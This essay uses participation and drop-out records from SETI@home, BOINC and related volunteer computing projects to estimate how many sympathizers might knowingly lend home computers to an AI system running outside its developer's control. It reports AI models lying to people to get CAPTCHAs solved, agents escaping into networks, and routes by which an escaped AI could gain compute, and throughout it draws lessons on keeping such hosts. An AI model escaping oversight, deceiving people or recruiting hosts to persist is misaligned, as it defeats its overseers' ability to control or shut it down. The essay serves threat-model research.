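# Volunteer computing as a precedent for people hosting an AI system on home computers

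## How volunteer computing works and how its participants are counted

In volunteer computing, people lend their own computers, without pay, to run large batches of independent computing jobs. The owner of a desktop or laptop installs a program that runs calculations for a research group whenever the machine has spare capacity. The earliest projects, in 1996 and 1997, dealt with prime numbers and cryptography. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations, made the practice famous in 1999. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, developed alongside it.

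Most later projects run on BOINC, free software from the University of California, Berkeley, that handles the data traffic between a research group and its volunteers' computers. Its author, David Anderson, co-founded SETI@home. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) describes the software in detail, and *A brief history of BOINC* (Anderson, 2022) gives a franker account of how the effort went. Folding@home uses its own software but resembles SETI@home in many ways.

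### The life of a job

The owner first installs the client, the program that fetches jobs, runs them and sends back results. The owner then chooses a project, an organization that supplies jobs and runs the server that hands them out, opens an account with the project and links the client to it. An owner can join several projects and set what share of the machine each one gets.

After that, the owner doesn't have to do anything else. From time to time the client sends the server a description of the computer (its operating system, processors, memory and free disk space) and requests enough work to fill its queue. The server selects jobs that the computer can probably finish by their deadlines, and the client downloads the input files and the program that will process them. Once the owner has picked a project, the server decides which jobs the computer runs, and the project can update the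 program without involving the owner again. Anderson wanted this because in the first version of SETI@home, all the volunteers had to reinstall the software every time the scientific code changed.

The job then runs at the lowest priority the operating system offers, so anything the owner is doing comes first. Jobs on a graphics processor perform badly at low priority, so BOINC runs them at normal priority instead, and Anderson admits that they can make a film stutter. Owners can limit the hours when jobs run, the disk space they use and their share of processor time. Every few minutes the client has the program save its progress, so little work is lost if the computer is switched off. When the job ends, the client uploads the output and reports the job as done.

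The server cannot rely on getting correct output. A job may crash, faulty hardware or a dishonest volunteer may produce a wrong result, or the owner may lose interest and never return one. Each job therefore has a deadline, often a few weeks away, after which the server sends a fresh copy to another volunteer. Many projects also send every job to two unrelated computers and compare the answers, using a third computer to settle disagreements. This halves the useful capacity, so BOINC checks a host's work only occasionally once the host has returned a run of correct results. The server grants credit for validated work. Credit is a score shown on public leader boards and has no cash value in itself. One unit represents a day's work by a processor that benchmarks at a billion arithmetic operations per second. Most counts of active participants depend on credit.

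### Which work suits home computers, and who pays

Volunteer computing works for jobs that are independent of each other and not urgent. A project can split a radio survey into millions of pieces, and a piece returned three weeks late does not affect the others. The number of jobs finished per day matters, not how soon any particular one finishes. Anderson would like a typical job to take about an hour, partly to keep volunteers interested, but Climateprediction.net, a climate modelling project, had jobs that ran for six months on some machines.

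Volunteer computing is poorly suited to work that needs very large memory or storage, or that moves a lot of data for each hour of computing. It is also poorly suited to work in which many computers must stay synchronized, because home machines differ enormously in speed and drop out without warning. A group at the University of Houston spent several years on Volpex, a system meant to overcome this problem. Anderson reports that it ran one real application in a limited setting and that nobody ever put it to use. As Anderson described it in 2018, BOINC also had no direct support for finishing a job as fast as possible or for guaranteeing a completion time in advance.

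Owners pay for the computer, the electricity and the internet connection. The project pays for a few servers and the people who look after them, which Anderson put at around $100,000 a year for a typical project. Several projects of that size each averaged about one petaFLOPS, a million billion arithmetic operations per second. He estimated that renting the same capacity from Amazon would cost $42 million a year, or 420 times as much. That comparison relies on a 2010 study of Amazon's service, which was already old when he used it. It also leaves out what the owners spend, which accounts for much of the apparent saving.

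A desktop that draws an extra 100 watts around the clock uses 72 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs the household about $14 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Anderson puts the market value of the computing at a dollar or two per month. On these rough assumptions, the market value of the computing would not cover the electricity, so an owner who keeps the client running is making a small monthly donation and also puts up with a hotter machine and a louder fan.

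### Four ways to count the same project

Reports of a project's size use at least four units. A registered account belongs to anyone who ever signed up, whether or not they still take part. An active user is an account that has returned work within some recent period. A host is one computer that runs a client. Hosts usually outnumber people because one volunteer may own several computers. An active host is one that has returned work within the same recent period.

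Suppose that an invented project, Coastline@home, has modelled storm surges for twelve years.

| Count | What it covers | Coastline@home |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | Everyone who ever signed up | 2,400,000 |
| Hosts | Every computer that ever ran the client | 3,600,000 |
| Active hosts | Computers that returned work in the past 30 days | 210,000 |
| Active users | Accounts that returned work in the past 30 days | 70,000 |

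The project can truthfully say that more than two million people have joined, that more than 200,000 computers are at work, or that 70,000 volunteers support it. Even the count of active hosts overstates how many are available at any moment. Anderson cites studies in which desktop computers were available for volunteer work about 60% of the time. At that rate, about 126,000 of the 210,000 active hosts would be available at once.

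Real projects show the same gaps, and sometimes wider ones. LHC@home runs simulations for the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. Its *Server status* (2025) page for 14 October lists 178,872 users who had ever earned credit, of whom 1,486 (less than 1%) had earned any recently. Of the 605,127 computers that had ever earned credit, 27,064 had earned any recently. One team's page on LHC@home (2025) lists 555 members, of whom 418 had ever earned credit and 8 were active.

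Those numbers also work out to 18 active computers per active user, far more than most households own. In an older forum thread, *BOINCstats and number of users*, a volunteer gave figures that work out to about three per user (roughly 20,100 active hosts to 6,700 contributing users) and mentioned that he had eight machines himself. The project capped sign-ups at the time. The newer ratio is probably higher because a few owners with racks or whole computer rooms now supply much of the capacity. If so, the number of machines is a poor measure of how many people have chosen to help.

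Lifetime counts of hosts can be even more misleading. One copy of the *Server status* page for NumberFields@home, a mathematics project, showed 16,210 users and 2,712,065 computers that had ever earned credit, or about 167 computers per user. Volunteers could not plausibly have owned that many. Probably the server records a new host when it fails to recognize an old one, or somebody ran the client on large numbers of short-lived rented machines. Only 10,826 of the computers and 1,863 of the users had earned credit recently. Sign-up counts are no more reliable. The same page recorded 1,774 new accounts in the preceding 24 hours but only 24 new computers, so most of those accounts evidently had no new computer attached, and many may have been spam.

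The count also depends on how "recent" is defined. According to a reply in the forum thread *How many active crunchers are there currently?* (2012), BOINCstats, a widely used statistics site, treats a member or host as active if it has returned a result within 30 days. BOINC itself keeps a running average of credit that halves with every week without new work, so the average for a host that has quit falls gradually. New hosts can also be slow to appear, because a volunteer whose first job has a two-week deadline may not return a result for two weeks.

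Even volunteers can be unsure whether a host count includes all registered hosts or only active ones. In *More than 50.000 hosts crunching for Einstein@Home*, a forum thread from a project that looks for gravitational waves, one member congratulated the project on its 50,000 active hosts. Another asked how he knew that all the registered hosts were active. A third pointed to the chart's title, "Total number of hosts (last 30 days)", which could mean either the hosts active within 30 days or the total of all hosts, plotted over the past month.

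### An AI system in need of machines

Some threat models in AI safety suppose an AI system that runs outside its developer's control. Such a system would need computers, and one possible source is sympathizers, who would knowingly lend theirs because they favour the system or its cause, and not for pay. Nobody can count sympathizers in advance, but millions of people have already let strangers' programs run on their home computers for the sake of a cause, and the projects kept records. An estimate based on those records of how many sympathizers would host an AI system, and for how long, has to use active users for the number of people and active hosts for the number of machines, and allow for how fast both decline.

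METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed an early and influential version of the supposition in July 2023, when it was still named ARC Evals. It called this threat model autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarizes it as whether an AI agent can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The threat model did not require the agent to be able to break out of its developer's systems first. METR developed the idea further in 2024 under the name rogue replication.

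Such an agent would have to acquire computing power, among other resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes METR's 2023 tests, in which GPT-4 and Claude models could navigate websites to obtain computing resources and set up basic servers. They could also persuade people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Those models are long out of date. Someone who solves a CAPTCHA for a model in this way helps for a moment under a false impression, which is very different from lending a computer for months.

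Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe other routes. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an AI system that can obtain cryptocurrency can use it to get almost anything else, including computing power. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a single person can cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. That person is a kind of willing helper, but acts only once, whereas a host has to keep the machine running. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) includes both labour and computing power among the things an escaped agent might accumulate. In its hypothetical scenario, the agent gets machines from the developer's cluster, from cloud accounts it has compromised, and later from services it pays for.

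In the best-known real incident of this kind so far, agents from OpenAI got into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. They reached the open internet without anyone's approval, but, as *on the loose* points out, the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI could eventually have found those machines and switched them off. An AI system running on other people's computers would not have that weakness, which is why the supply of such computers matters.

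Some owners of those computers might be paid to host the system. Charity Engine, a company that built its business on BOINC, entered its hosts in a lottery because a dollar or two per month would motivate nobody, but a large prize might. Paid hosts need not care about the cause, and their number depends mainly on the budget. Other owners might be deceived into believing, for example, that they were helping medical research, and they might stop helping once they found out. Others might be hacked, the case that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) examines, and their opinion of AI would then be irrelevant.

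The question here concerns only willing participants who know whose workloads their computer runs, expect no payment, and are free to stop. They don't need to understand every job. Hardly any SETI@home volunteers could have said what their computer was calculating at a given time, but they knew who had sent the work and what it was for.

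## SETI@home, 1999 to 2020

David Gedye thought of the project in early 1995 and told David Anderson, for whom he had been a teaching assistant as a graduate student at Berkeley. Radio searches for other civilizations can use almost any amount of computing power, and Gedye proposed to borrow it from the public over the internet. The astronomers Woody Sullivan and Dan Werthimer joined them, but the group had to wait years for money. According to *SETI@home completes a decade of ET search* (2009), development began in 1998 with initial funds from The Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, and the film company Paramount Pictures. Gedye dropped out along the way. Eric Korpela wrote the scientific code, and Anderson wrote most of the rest, including the screen saver. The project opened to the public on 17 May 1999.

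Most of the data came from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. A recorder there stored part of the incoming signal while other astronomers pointed the telescope for their own work. Staff shipped the recordings to Berkeley, where a program cut them into jobs, each covering 107 seconds of signal in a band about 10 kilohertz wide. Each home computer searched its job for brief rises in power at nearly a single frequency, which no known natural source produces.

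### The first year

Sign-ups reached 200,000 by the end of the first week (Cooper, *This SETI program is chasing down its final 100 signals*, 2026). They passed a million within three months (The Christian Science Monitor, *SETI@home@10*, 2009) and stood at about two million after a year.

The team had expected far fewer people, though accounts differ on how many. At the first anniversary, SpaceNews gave the initial estimate as 200,000 to 300,000. The Planetary Society's *Searching for ET at Home* (2004), published at the fifth, gave it as a few thousand, and Cooper puts it at 50,000 with luck. The SpaceNews figure is probably the most reliable because it was printed closest to the launch, and it was too low by a factor of about ten.

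Anderson links the surge to the press, which covered the project heavily for about a year. The project peaked at about one million active participants, according to *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how it collected and processed its data. The number gradually declined once the coverage subsided.

Mithral's *The People's Supercomputer* (2000) gives a lower count from the time, half a million steady participants among about two million members. "Steady" may be a stricter test than "active", and the peak may have come at a different time. Anderson also recalls that the project at one point received over 1,000 years of computer time per day. That is the output of 365,000 machines running without a break, or of about 600,000 machines each available 60% of the time. On these figures, between a quarter and a half of the people who had signed up by mid-2000 were still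 taking part.

New accounts kept arriving after press coverage faded. SpaceNews reported 2,000 new participants a day in May 2000. Guinness World Records' *Largest distributed computing project* lists 4,320,471 users on 18 March 2003, an average of about 2,200 new users a day between the two dates. Even so, the number of active users fell. If it went from a million to the 600,000 that Anderson remembers from before the move to BOINC, more than 2.5 million people must have quit within about four years or signed up without ever really starting.

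### The move to BOINC

SETI@home moved from its original client to BOINC over 2004 and 2005. The move was meant to end the repeated reinstalling, but it required one more installation, with less familiar steps. The owner had to choose SETI@home from several projects and link the client to an account there, and the new client had more settings to understand. The purpose of the work and the people running it stayed the same.

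According to Anderson, the number of volunteers fell from about 600,000 to about 300,000, which he blames on the complexity of BOINC and a general dislike of change. He gave these round numbers from memory in a 2022 essay, but they fit the other counts reasonably well. In a CERN Courier article, the SETI@home group wrote that the project was running on about a million PCs. They called Japan's Earth Simulator the largest conventional supercomputer, which dates the article to between 2002 and 2004. A million computers among 600,000 volunteers is about 1.7 each, the same ratio as in 2009. At that ratio, the 350,000 computers that Korpela and colleagues report for 2006 would have belonged to about 210,000 people, which is plausible if the number of volunteers kept falling after the move to BOINC.

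The move probably caused only part of the loss. The number of participants had fallen from a million in 2000 to 600,000 in 2004, or about 12% a year, and at that rate the project would have lost about 100,000 more over eighteen months anyway. The other 200,000 or so, 40% of those who would otherwise have stayed, left because of the change.

Some of these volunteers presumably decided that the new program was not worth the trouble. Others may have forgotten that the old one was still running. The second group had not turned against the project, but they had remained volunteers only because nobody asked them to do anything. Anderson's figures cannot show how large each group was. The old client had also needed reinstalling from time to time, so many of the volunteers of 2004 must already have reinstalled it. This suggests that the unfamiliar steps put people off more than the download did.

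An estimate of how many sympathizers would host an AI system has to allow for losses of this kind. A few minutes of extra effort seems to have led about two in five existing volunteers to quit, and they had no reason to fear legal trouble or disapproval. Sympathizers who care more about the cause than a typical SETI@home volunteer did might tolerate more effort. Even so, far more people will probably say they would help than will complete the installation, and some of those who do will drop out whenever they have to do something new.

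### Fewer people, more computing

The project tried to stop the decline. Experienced volunteers answered newcomers' questions on message boards and over Skype, and leader boards listed those who supplied the most computing. Volunteers could also form teams, which led some to recruit friends and relatives. According to Korpela and colleagues, a few bought machines with several graphics processors just to run SETI@home. These efforts didn't reverse the decline, although it might have been faster without them.

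*Ten Years Later Still Not Even A Squeak From ET* (Sander, 2009), written for the university for the tenth anniversary, gave separate counts of people and machines. *Analyzing Data from 5 Million SETI@home Users* (Cooper, Madsen and Scheetz, 2021) put the total number of participants over the project's life at 5.2 million.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999, first week | 200,000 | Registered accounts | Cooper |
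| August 1999 | Over 1 million | Registered accounts | The Christian Science Monitor |
| May 2000 | About 2 million | Registered accounts | Mithral |
| May 2000 | 500,000 | Active users ("steady participants") | Mithral |
| Peak, around 2000 | About 1 million | Active users | Korpela and colleagues |
| March 2003 | 4,320,471 | Registered accounts | Guinness World Records |
| Between 2002 and 2004 | About 1 million | Active hosts | CERN Courier |
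| May 2004 | Nearly 5 million | Registered accounts | The Planetary Society |
| Before the move to BOINC | About 600,000 | Active users, probably | Anderson |
| After the move | About 300,000 | Active users, probably | Anderson |
| 2006 | 350,000 | Active hosts | Korpela and colleagues |
| May 2009 | 140,000 | Active users | Sander |
| May 2009 | 235,000 | Active hosts | Sander |
| 2020 | 140,000 | Active hosts | Korpela and colleagues |
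| March 2020 | About 91,000 | Active users | Often quoted; unconfirmed |
| Whole life of the project | 5.2 million | Registered accounts | Cooper and colleagues |

Most of the apparent contradictions in the figures come from confusing accounts, people and computers. The figure of 140,000 is the easiest to misread, because it refers to people in 2009 and to computers in 2020. The project lost 40% of its computers over those eleven years, but a reader who took both figures for the same measure would conclude that it had held steady.

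The figure of 91,000 active users is usually given alongside 145,000 active hosts, or computers. The host figure is close to the 140,000 computers reported in the project's own paper. The user figure has no such support, but it is probably about right, because it implies 1.6 computers per person, close to the 2009 ratio.

Charlene Anderson (2006), in *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer*, wrote of nearly six million participants, but later sources give lower totals of five million and 5.2 million. She may have counted some people twice, once under the old client and again under BOINC, or rounded up.

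The number of active computers fell by more than 10% a year between 2006 and 2009, but by less than 5% a year from then until 2020. Total computing power grew from about 100 trillion operations per second in 2006 to 600 trillion in 2020, so the average computer was contributing about 15 times as much by the end. Much of the gain came from graphics processors, which did 86% of the computing on Windows machines. A project can therefore lose many of its hosts and still gain a lot of capacity. For an AI system too, the number of hosts would be a poor guide to capacity without some idea of the hardware.

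Reports of the total amount of computing also disagree. Korpela and colleagues give roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. The Register's *After 1.5 million days of computer time, SETI@home heads home to probe* gives 2.6 × 10²³ since 2002. That leaves out the first years, but the computers used then were too slow to account for the difference. The "1.5 million days" in the headline must be a mistake, probably for 1.5 million years. The 140,000 computers of 2020 would have needed only 11 days to supply 1.5 million days of computer time, and The Planetary Society had already counted nearly two million years by 2004.

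### What the computing found

SETI@home stopped sending out work on 31 March 2020. Anderson told The Register that the project had reached the stage of analysing its data and writing up the results, as any experiment eventually does. Staffing was also a reason. Korpela told Cooper and colleagues that just four people ran SETI@home most of the time, and that keeping it going left them no time for the analysis.

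That analysis was long overdue. The home computers had done only the first stage, picking out brief signals, and the team's early software for the second stage was far too slow. By about 2016, volunteers' computers had been producing signals for 17 years, but Anderson told Cooper that until then "we didn't really know what we were going to do" with them.

*SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the paper on data collection, describes what happened to the 12 billion signals. Software on a computer cluster in Germany first discarded those that looked like interference from transmitters on Earth. It then grouped the rest into about 20 million candidates, each a set of signals, sometimes detected years apart, that could have come from one point in the sky. People had to inspect the candidates by eye and managed only the top thousand or so. They kept about 200, and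 the team obtained 23 hours on FAST, a larger radio telescope in China, enough to observe 92 of them again for 15 minutes each.

By August 2025, FAST had covered 80 of the 92. The project's paper says these observations began in September 2022, and *SETI at FAST in China* (2023) confirms that FAST observed 51 of the sky regions that year, although Cooper dates the start to July 2025. In KTVU's *UC Berkeley scientists focus on 100 radio signals in search of extraterrestrial*, Anderson said that half of about 100 sources had been checked without a hit, a figure that may come from those 51. He thought a hit among the rest was unlikely. In August 2026, Space Daily's *For 21 years, millions of volunteers let UC Berkeley use their home* still described the remaining candidates as worth a second look.

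The search did set a limit on how strong an undetected signal could be. The team planted artificial signals in the data and checked whether the software ranked them among the top thousand candidates. It did so for at least 80% of those above a certain strength, which depended on the type of signal. A real, lasting signal of that strength in the same part of the sky would therefore probably have been found too. The limit is strictest for signals less than 0.1 hertz wide, but for those it covers only about 2% of the sky, because the telescope was usually moving too fast. SETI@home could detect weaker signals than other surveys of large areas of sky, but it covered a much narrower range of frequencies.

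The published candidates all come from data recorded after 2006, when Arecibo got a receiver more than ten times as sensitive as the old one. The new observations superseded all the earlier ones, so the jobs that a million people's computers ran around 2000 contributed nothing to the final list, though they did show that volunteer computing worked.

### Two decades without a detection

Anderson had expected SETI@home to run for perhaps five years. After almost 21 years without a detection, it still had about 140,000 computers and perhaps 90,000 people, or roughly 9% of the peak. The steepest losses came after the press coverage faded and when the software changed, and neither was related to the results. Volunteers knew from the start that the odds were poor, and people have few occasions to reconsider running a client that needs no attention.

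These figures describe the volunteers as a group, in which newcomers kept replacing people who left. They don't show how many of the 2020 volunteers had also taken part in 1999, or directly measure how long a typical machine stayed in the project, which other researchers measured from the project's records. Some volunteers were committed enough to write faster versions of the client for particular processors without pay, and the project adopted many of these as official versions.

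A sympathizer might likewise keep hosting an AI system for years without seeing any benefit, if hosting cost little and took no effort. SETI@home can't show how long a core of such volunteers would last, because the team stopped sending out work while volunteers were still returning results. If the number of computers had kept falling at the rate of the last eleven years, it would not have halved again until about 2034.

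## BOINC, 2004 to 2026

SETI@home lost many of its volunteers when it moved to BOINC, but those who stayed could now lend their computers to other projects as well. Anderson and Gedye had wanted this from the beginning. They thought of volunteer computing as a tool for every science, and for a while they owned the domain bigscience.com. Anderson wrote the core of BOINC in late 2001 and early 2002, mostly in a Berkeley café. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for much of the later development.

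### One client, many projects

The first BOINC project, Predictor@home, came from Michela Taufer at the Scripps Institute in 2004. Other early projects included Climateprediction.net, Einstein@Home and IBM's World Community Grid. Volunteers with several computers could use an account manager, a website that stores a list of their chosen projects. As Anderson describes it, the client periodically checks the site, joins the projects on the list and leaves any others, so a volunteer can redirect all their machines by changing the list once. BOINC also added up each person's credit across projects, because Anderson feared that people would otherwise stay with one project.

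The Berkeley team maintained the software and published a list of projects it had vetted. Each project had to do everything else itself, including running a server and website, adapting its programs to Windows, Mac and Linux, and recruiting volunteers. Anderson calls this a free market. He expected competition for volunteers to make the projects seek publicity, but he now thinks the arrangement severely stunted BOINC's growth. A research group had to invest a great deal before it knew whether anyone would volunteer a computer. After the first few years, only about one new project a year appeared, often in a minor area of mathematics.

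Anderson tried to correct this with Science United, which he launched in 2017. Volunteers tell the site which areas of science they like, and it assigns them projects, so a new project is sure to get some computing power from the start. He later added BOINC Central, where scientists can submit jobs without running a server. The people who ran existing projects showed no interest, and some suspected a power grab. Anderson thinks they feared losing volunteers to new projects.

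### Active users and active hosts

*Computer sharing loses momentum* (Jones, 2014), an article in Nature, reported that BOINC's 47 projects had 245,000 active users among 2.7 million registrants. Active users had peaked at about 350,000 in 2008.

The BOINCstats site did not offer a history of active users, so a volunteer rebuilt one from archived copies of its pages. The history appeared in *BOINC - Active user trend*, an undated Steemit blog post, probably from 2017. After removing temporary surges at a few projects, the volunteer found that the number of active users had fallen by 112,013 in five years, or almost 40%, which implies a drop from roughly 285,000 to 170,000. With the temporary participants included, the total in 2018 may have been nearer 200,000. Anderson recalls 300,000 users in 2016, which looks too high, although Rosetta@home, a protein project, had a surge that October.

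*Quantifying online citizen science* (Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues, 2023) reports 71,188 active users in June 2021. BOINC-wide statistics for 13 August 2026 list 25,314, 93% below the peak. The decline accelerated from about 6% a year between 2008 and 2014 to 15% a year between 2014 and 2021 and 18% a year since then.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About 350,000 | Active users | Jones |
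| February 2014 | 245,000 | Active users | Jones |
| Around 2017 | About 170,000 | Active users, without temporary surges | Calculated from *BOINC - Active user trend* |
| December 2018 | About 700,000 | Active devices, all volunteer computing | Anderson |
| June 2021 | 71,188 | Active users | Strasser and colleagues |
| Between 2022 and 2026 | 60,000 | Computers | Anderson |
| August 2026 | 25,314 | Active users | BOINC-wide statistics |
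| August 2026 | 130,853 | Active hosts | BOINC-wide statistics |

The figures for computers are harder to reconcile. Anderson writes that the number fell from "a high of maybe 700K" to 60,000, but admits that he kept no records. His December 2018 paper also gives 700,000, but that figure covers all volunteer computing projects, presumably including Folding@home, and is for a date ten years after the number of BOINC users peaked. He may have remembered this figure and mistaken it for BOINC's.

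The lower figure of 60,000 computers is doubtful too. Anderson revised his essay in April 2026, but the passage that gives the figure describes the BOINC community "as of early 2022", so it could date from either year. The statistics for August 2026 list more than twice as many computers. The status pages of LHC@home and NumberFields@home alone showed nearly 38,000 recently active machines, though some may appear on both. For early 2022, 60,000 computers would mean about one per user, a lower ratio than at any BOINC project with known figures. Anderson may have used a stricter test of activity, or he may have remembered a count of people, since the number of active users must have passed 60,000 at about that time. The August 2026 count is better to use because it is dated and has a corresponding count of users.

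On that count, an active user has five computers on average, compared with 1.6 or 1.7 at SETI@home. BOINC's total computing power has hardly changed in recent years. Strasser and colleagues put it at 15 petaFLOPS in November 2022, and it was 15.2 in the August 2026 statistics. Most of the volunteers who left evidently supplied little. Contributions were already uneven at SETI@home, where the top 10% of participants did 71% of the work in November 2019 and the bottom half did 2%. If contributions to an AI system were distributed in the same way, a few hundred of several thousand hosts would supply most of its computing, and its capacity would depend on whether they stayed.

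### Why the numbers fell

Anderson thinks volunteers come from publicity. He says volunteer computing "converts publicity to FLOPs" and that the coverage has to be repeated, ideally every year or so. BOINC's first projects got almost none of the coverage that SETI@home had received. To make up for this, Anderson drew up a list of magazines and websites that volunteers could write to, but nobody wrote. The National Science Foundation considered helping with public-service advertisements but dropped the idea. When BOINC became available for Android phones, IBM assigned a publicist, whose work led to one story in a financial news outlet.

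Participation records support him. Strasser and colleagues found that fewer than half of those who join an online citizen science project and complete a task are still active a year later, so a project shrinks unless newcomers keep arriving. Until around 2013, the number of active volunteers at SETI@home fell while their combined years of experience stayed about the same. The average volunteer's experience therefore rose, as it would if few people joined while long-time volunteers stayed. But this does not prove that more coverage would have solved the problem. Lending a computer to science was a new idea in 1999, and both journalists and volunteers may have lost interest once it was familiar.

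An AI system running outside its developer's control would probably get plenty of press coverage, as SETI@home did in 1999, so a lack of publicity is unlikely to limit the number of hosts at first. A lack of publicity would matter later, when the first hosts had begun to leave and the story was no longer new.

Competition for volunteers among the projects may also have held BOINC back. Each project had its own name and website, and none became as famous as SETI@home. According to Strasser and colleagues, 36% of the people who had ever been active at SETI@home joined another BOINC project. More than 66% of the participants in MilkyWay@home, which models our galaxy, had started at a different project, mostly SETI@home. But competition cannot directly explain the fall in BOINC's total, because a volunteer who switches projects still counts as a BOINC user. Anderson concedes that Folding@home,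 which never joined BOINC, is holding steady and must have done something right.

Volunteers switched between projects in the physical and life sciences as readily as they switched within either field, so some must have cared more about volunteer computing itself than about the particular cause. BOINC's total therefore overstates how many people will lend a computer to any one cause.

Anderson also blames the interface. Early versions looked like a spreadsheet, and volunteers had to type in a project's web address to join it. The developers heard mostly from enthusiasts on the message boards, who wanted more information and more settings. This complexity must have deterred some newcomers, but it doesn't explain the timing of the later decline well, because the number of users peaked four years after BOINC's launch and kept falling even after volunteers could choose projects from a menu.

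Anderson has many complaints about institutions and companies. Berkeley's press office had helped to promote SETI@home but took no interest in BOINC. He proposed that universities use their computer lab machines for their own projects, but only the University of Westminster did so, and only for a short time. His talks at Amazon and Google around 2008 drew small, negative audiences. Microsoft made a vague offer of technical help and later withdrew it. Anderson suspects that the cloud computing companies saw volunteer computing as competition, but indifference could equally explain the events he describes. More support would probably have produced more projects, but it was not essential for attracting volunteers, since a million people joined SETI@home without a corporate campaign.

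Finally, Anderson thinks that heat, noise, electricity costs and a fear that the software is unsafe put off more people than he had expected. He also believes that people have become less willing to make sacrifices for the public good and more distrustful of science. *BOINC - Active user trend* predicted that more people would take part in the northern winter, but its reconstruction shows no seasonal pattern. This is a rough check on whether heat drove many people away, since some of them should have dropped out every summer. It would miss owners who only cut back, because anyone who returned a single result in a month counted as active.

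### Other kinds of citizen science

Strasser and colleagues, including Anderson, provide a better test. They collected records of more than 14 million accounts on 16 large projects from 1999 to June 2021 and sorted the projects by what participants do. The computing group contains SETI@home and the next nine largest BOINC projects, but not Folding@home. In the analysing group, people classify images or solve scientific puzzles on websites such as Zooniverse. In the nature group, they report sightings of birds, other animals and plants to eBird and iNaturalist.

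| Activity | Accounts by June 2021 | Active in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (BOINC) | 6.4 million | 71,188 |
| Analysing images and puzzles | 3.0 million | 22,541 |
| Observing nature | 4.8 million | 665,466 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the number of active participants fell in computing and analysing but rose sharply in nature observation. Accounts on the two nature sites were doubling about every 18 months. June is one of the busiest months for watching wildlife, and part of the growth came from birdwatchers moving an existing hobby online. Even allowing for both, nine times as many people were recording nature as were lending computers, so willingness to do unpaid work for science had clearly not collapsed.

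The decline in the analysing group also weakens the argument that BOINC lost volunteers because of its interface and running costs. Classifying galaxies on a website requires no client and adds almost nothing to the electricity bill, yet these projects lost participants too. Nature observation differs because people already did it for pleasure, and Strasser and colleagues point out that it can rely on communities that have been well organized for more than a century. A BOINC volunteer has nothing to do once the client is running, and few had belonged to any comparable community before they joined. On this evidence, sympathizers who already belonged to a community built around an AI system would probably be a more lasting source of hosts than people who had read about it in the news.

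### Deals with manufacturers

Anderson also tried to reach people through the companies that made their devices. Intel backed a promotion called Progress Thru Processors, which let Facebook users sign up, download BOINC and follow their statistics without leaving the site. Anderson says it never caught on, although it removed several of the steps he blames for putting people off.

In 2012 the Taiwanese phone maker HTC planned to install BOINC on its new flagship phone and offer it to buyers during setup. Anderson met the company's president. A month before the launch, Samsung released a better and cheaper phone. HTC's market share collapsed, and the company lost interest in the plan.

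Sony installed BOINC, already linked to World Community Grid, on its laptops and asked buyers during setup whether they wanted to take part. World Community Grid gained about 40,000 computers this way, but the arrangement did not last long, and Anderson doubts that Sony ever promoted it. In 2019 he and another developer made a version of BOINC for the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which never used it. Suzuki paid him the same year to advise on running BOINC in parked cars, and that project ended with a demonstration.

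These plans failed for commercial reasons before the public had much chance to respond. BOINC was a minor addition to another company's product, and often only one person or team there supported it. The Sony deal, the only one with a known result, shows that tens of thousands of owners will agree to take part when a familiar company has installed the software and they only have to say yes. The proportion who agreed can't be calculated without the number of laptops sold. Most of these owners had probably never looked for a way to donate computing, so their response is weak evidence of how many people would host an AI system on their own initiative.

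Uruguay may be another case where access to hardware mattered. Strasser and colleagues found that it had more BOINC participants per inhabitant than any other country, over two per thousand. They note that Uruguay had the highest literacy rate in Latin America and had been a testing ground for One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied schoolchildren with computers. They do not show that the laptops caused the high participation. The figure is still a useful benchmark, because even in the leading country only about one person in 500 took part.

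### After SETI@home stopped

When SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020, perhaps 90,000 active volunteers had to choose between joining another project and stopping. Most already had the necessary software installed, and adding a project took a few minutes.

BOINC's total suggests that most of SETI@home's volunteers stopped volunteering. If the roughly 170,000 long-term BOINC users of 2017 had continued to decline at the same rate, about 10% a year, some 130,000 would have remained by March 2020. If only 36% of SETI@home's volunteers had then stayed in BOINC, the same share that had joined a second project over SETI@home's lifetime, the total would have dropped to about 72,000. The actual count in June 2021 was 71,188.

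The match is closer than such rough inputs justify. The 36% covers everyone who was ever active at SETI@home, and the volunteers active in 2020 were probably more committed. The pandemic also brought new people to BOINC in the same months, and some of them had left by June 2021. But if most of SETI@home's volunteers had moved to other projects, the total should have been well above 100,000.

A sympathizer's loyalty to one AI system may be equally hard to transfer. If the authorities shut that system down, most of its hosts might stop hosting, even if another system could use the same software. Those who switched to another system would probably be the more active hosts, and they might own a large share of the machines.

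### World Community Grid changes hands

IBM began running World Community Grid in 2004 as part of its charitable work. The project distributes jobs for research on diseases and other humanitarian problems. UHN Foundation's *Community-based supercomputer coming to Krembil Research Institute* announced on 13 September 2021 that Krembil, part of a hospital network in Toronto, had taken over the project from IBM. Igor Jurisica, a senior scientist at Krembil, oversaw the transfer. UHN Research's *Join the World Community Grid* names three Canadian computing organizations that were to work with Krembil.

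The World Community Grid then evidently ran below capacity, though it is unclear how long the outages lasted. In a letter to members, reposted on a forum of the hardware maker EVGA, the grid's team wrote that its mandate was to restore and maintain full capacity, and that it would now prepare to take on new projects.

On 8 January 2023, nearly sixteen months after the announcement, World Community Grid had about 23,000 active users and 57,000 active computers. The number of active users just before the transfer is uncertain, but it cannot have exceeded 71,188, the number of people active in all of BOINC in June 2021. The project therefore had at least 32% as many active users as before, and probably a much higher share, because many of those 71,188 people contributed only to other projects. Some of the 23,000 may have been newcomers.

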